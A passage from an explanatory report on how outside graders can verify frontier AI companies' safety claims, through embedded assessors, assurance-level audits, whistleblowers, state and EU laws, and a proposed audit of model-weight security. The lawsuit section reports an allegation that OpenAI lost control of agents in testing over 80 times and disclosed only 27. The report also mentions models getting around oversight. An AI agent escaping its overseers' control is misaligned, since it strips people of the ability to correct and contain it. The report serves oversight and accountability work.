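Critics still consider the pilots much weaker than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem really able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its evaluations over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

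Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and keeps the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the objection. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

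The most relevant criticism for graders comes from thezvi, who observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments examine the models, the tests and the monitoring. That information is useful, but a grader checking whether OpenAI kept a particular promise in its framework will probably need other evidence.

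### Audits with a stated level of assurance

AVERI has proposed audits to fill this gap. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The same month, Brundage (2026) and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover information security, the use of models inside the company and the way it makes safety decisions, three areas in which graders now depend heavily on self-disclosure.

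The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels and recommends the first as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At higher levels, readers can have more confidence in the auditor's findings. The levels measure the quality of the audit, not the safety of the company, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

A grader could print the level of verification next to each score. Readers could then see whether "Tests for bioweapons risk: yes" came from a box the company ticked or from an auditor who had seen the raw results. However, companies would still choose and probably pay the auditor, unless a law or a standards body set the rules.

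### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that reviewers didn't think to ask about, as one did with OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o. Internal emails or test logs are stronger evidence than an employee's memory, especially if a second person confirms them.

An employee who reports a problem can't show how typical it is. Most employees see only their own team's work, and those who speak up may be the ones who had the worst experiences or have a dispute with the company. Graders also can't obtain this kind of evidence on demand.

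A company doesn't control whether its employees disclose information publicly, but it can make doing so risky. OpenAI told FLI that its employment agreements have confidentiality clauses that could limit public disclosure, with exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators. Because FLI isn't a regulator, an employee who could safely take a concern to a government agency might still break an agreement by taking it to a grader like FLI.

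California's SB 53 has the same limit. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it, but not if they talk to graders or journalists.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the embedded assessors will learn less from their interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

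### Laws that make companies publish, and laws that let someone check

Laws that require companies to publish safety information produce more self-disclosure, with a penalty for lying. Laws can also require companies to let someone else check them, which produces evidence beyond self-disclosure, though the public may never see it. The main laws differ in how much of each duty they impose.

| Law | What the company must publish | Who can check | What the public sees of the check |
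|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The attorney general, after suspecting a violation | Lawsuits, and a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't name companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its safety protocols | A new state office, which also receives incident reports | The office's yearly reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Its safety documents | An independent auditor, every year | A redacted or summarised version of the audit |
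| The EU's AI Act, enforceable against these companies since August 2026 | A summary of its training data | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test the model | Whatever the Commission decides to publish |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments and any outside evaluators when they release a new model. They may black out trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also send confidential reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

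The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is little money for a company like OpenAI, but a court ruling that it had lied about safety would hurt it more. The law makes it somewhat safer for FLI to trust official reports, but it doesn't provide for anyone to check them.

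Companies have already adapted their documents to regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, follows both the Californian and the European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Graders therefore cannot assume that it covers every powerful model OpenAI has.

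New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois goes furthest in checking companies' compliance, by requiring an audit under SB 315. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it may miss some of the lowest-ranked companies in FLI's index. A company can also pass the audit by following a framework that commits it to very little, so a grader would still have to judge the quality of the framework.

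The European Commission first used its power to request information in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. It can also order its own evaluation of a model and demand access to the source code. No American state has powers this strong under the laws above. However, the Commission has to protect trade secrets and has no duty to share its findings with graders. They may learn about a request only if it ends in a public decision.

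An ordinary lawsuit can reveal more information than a law written for AI. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His office had subpoenaed the company in September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

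If both figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of these incidents at most. That would be the first rough estimate of how much stays hidden at any AI company. But it comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as losing control. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and points to the detailed reports it has published. If the case goes to trial, a judge could make OpenAI produce documents and its staff testify under oath, but a settlement might keep most of that evidence private.

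### Checking one claim: the security of model weights

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. FLI now leaves its entry for weight security blank, and this requirement should give it a developer's claim to put there.

Graders can't verify the claim from most of the other sources. A tester who uses a model through its normal interface learns nothing about where the company stores the weights. OpenAI's four assessors are examining how the models behave and how OpenAI oversees them. An employee could reveal a weakness in the defences but probably couldn't confirm that all of them are sound. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, so the European Commission could demand the evidence, but it might not publish what it learned.

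The best candidate is an outside auditor with access to the company's systems and the right to publish a short result. The audit could work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a public standard beforehand. The research organisation RAND, for example, has described five levels of weight security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states.
2. The company lists every place where it keeps a copy of the weights. The auditor compares the list with storage and network records to look for forgotten copies.
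3. The auditor picks some of the people and programs that can reach the weights and checks whether each of them needs to.
4. A hired team of hackers tries to steal a harmless dummy file that the company protects in exactly the same way.
5. The company gets the full report, and the public gets a statement of a few lines.

The audit statement would give the standard and the level reached, the date, the models covered, any exceptions, and who paid. It would reveal very little to a thief, but it would let a grader change the entry from "claimed" to "checked". Cloud companies already buy similar audits. Customers can read the detailed report under a confidentiality agreement, and anyone can read a short version.

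A bad result is harder to publish safely, so the auditor could give the company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix the problem before publishing the statement. The contract has to set this deadline from the start. Otherwise companies could withhold the audits they fail, and graders would see only the passes.

A pass describes the defences only on the date of the test, and a hired team's failure to get in doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence agency would fail too. Under SB 315, the security of model weights would probably be checked this way only as far as the company's own framework makes promises about it, and not before 2028. Companies could have it checked sooner by the outside auditors they promised to work with under the White House accord.
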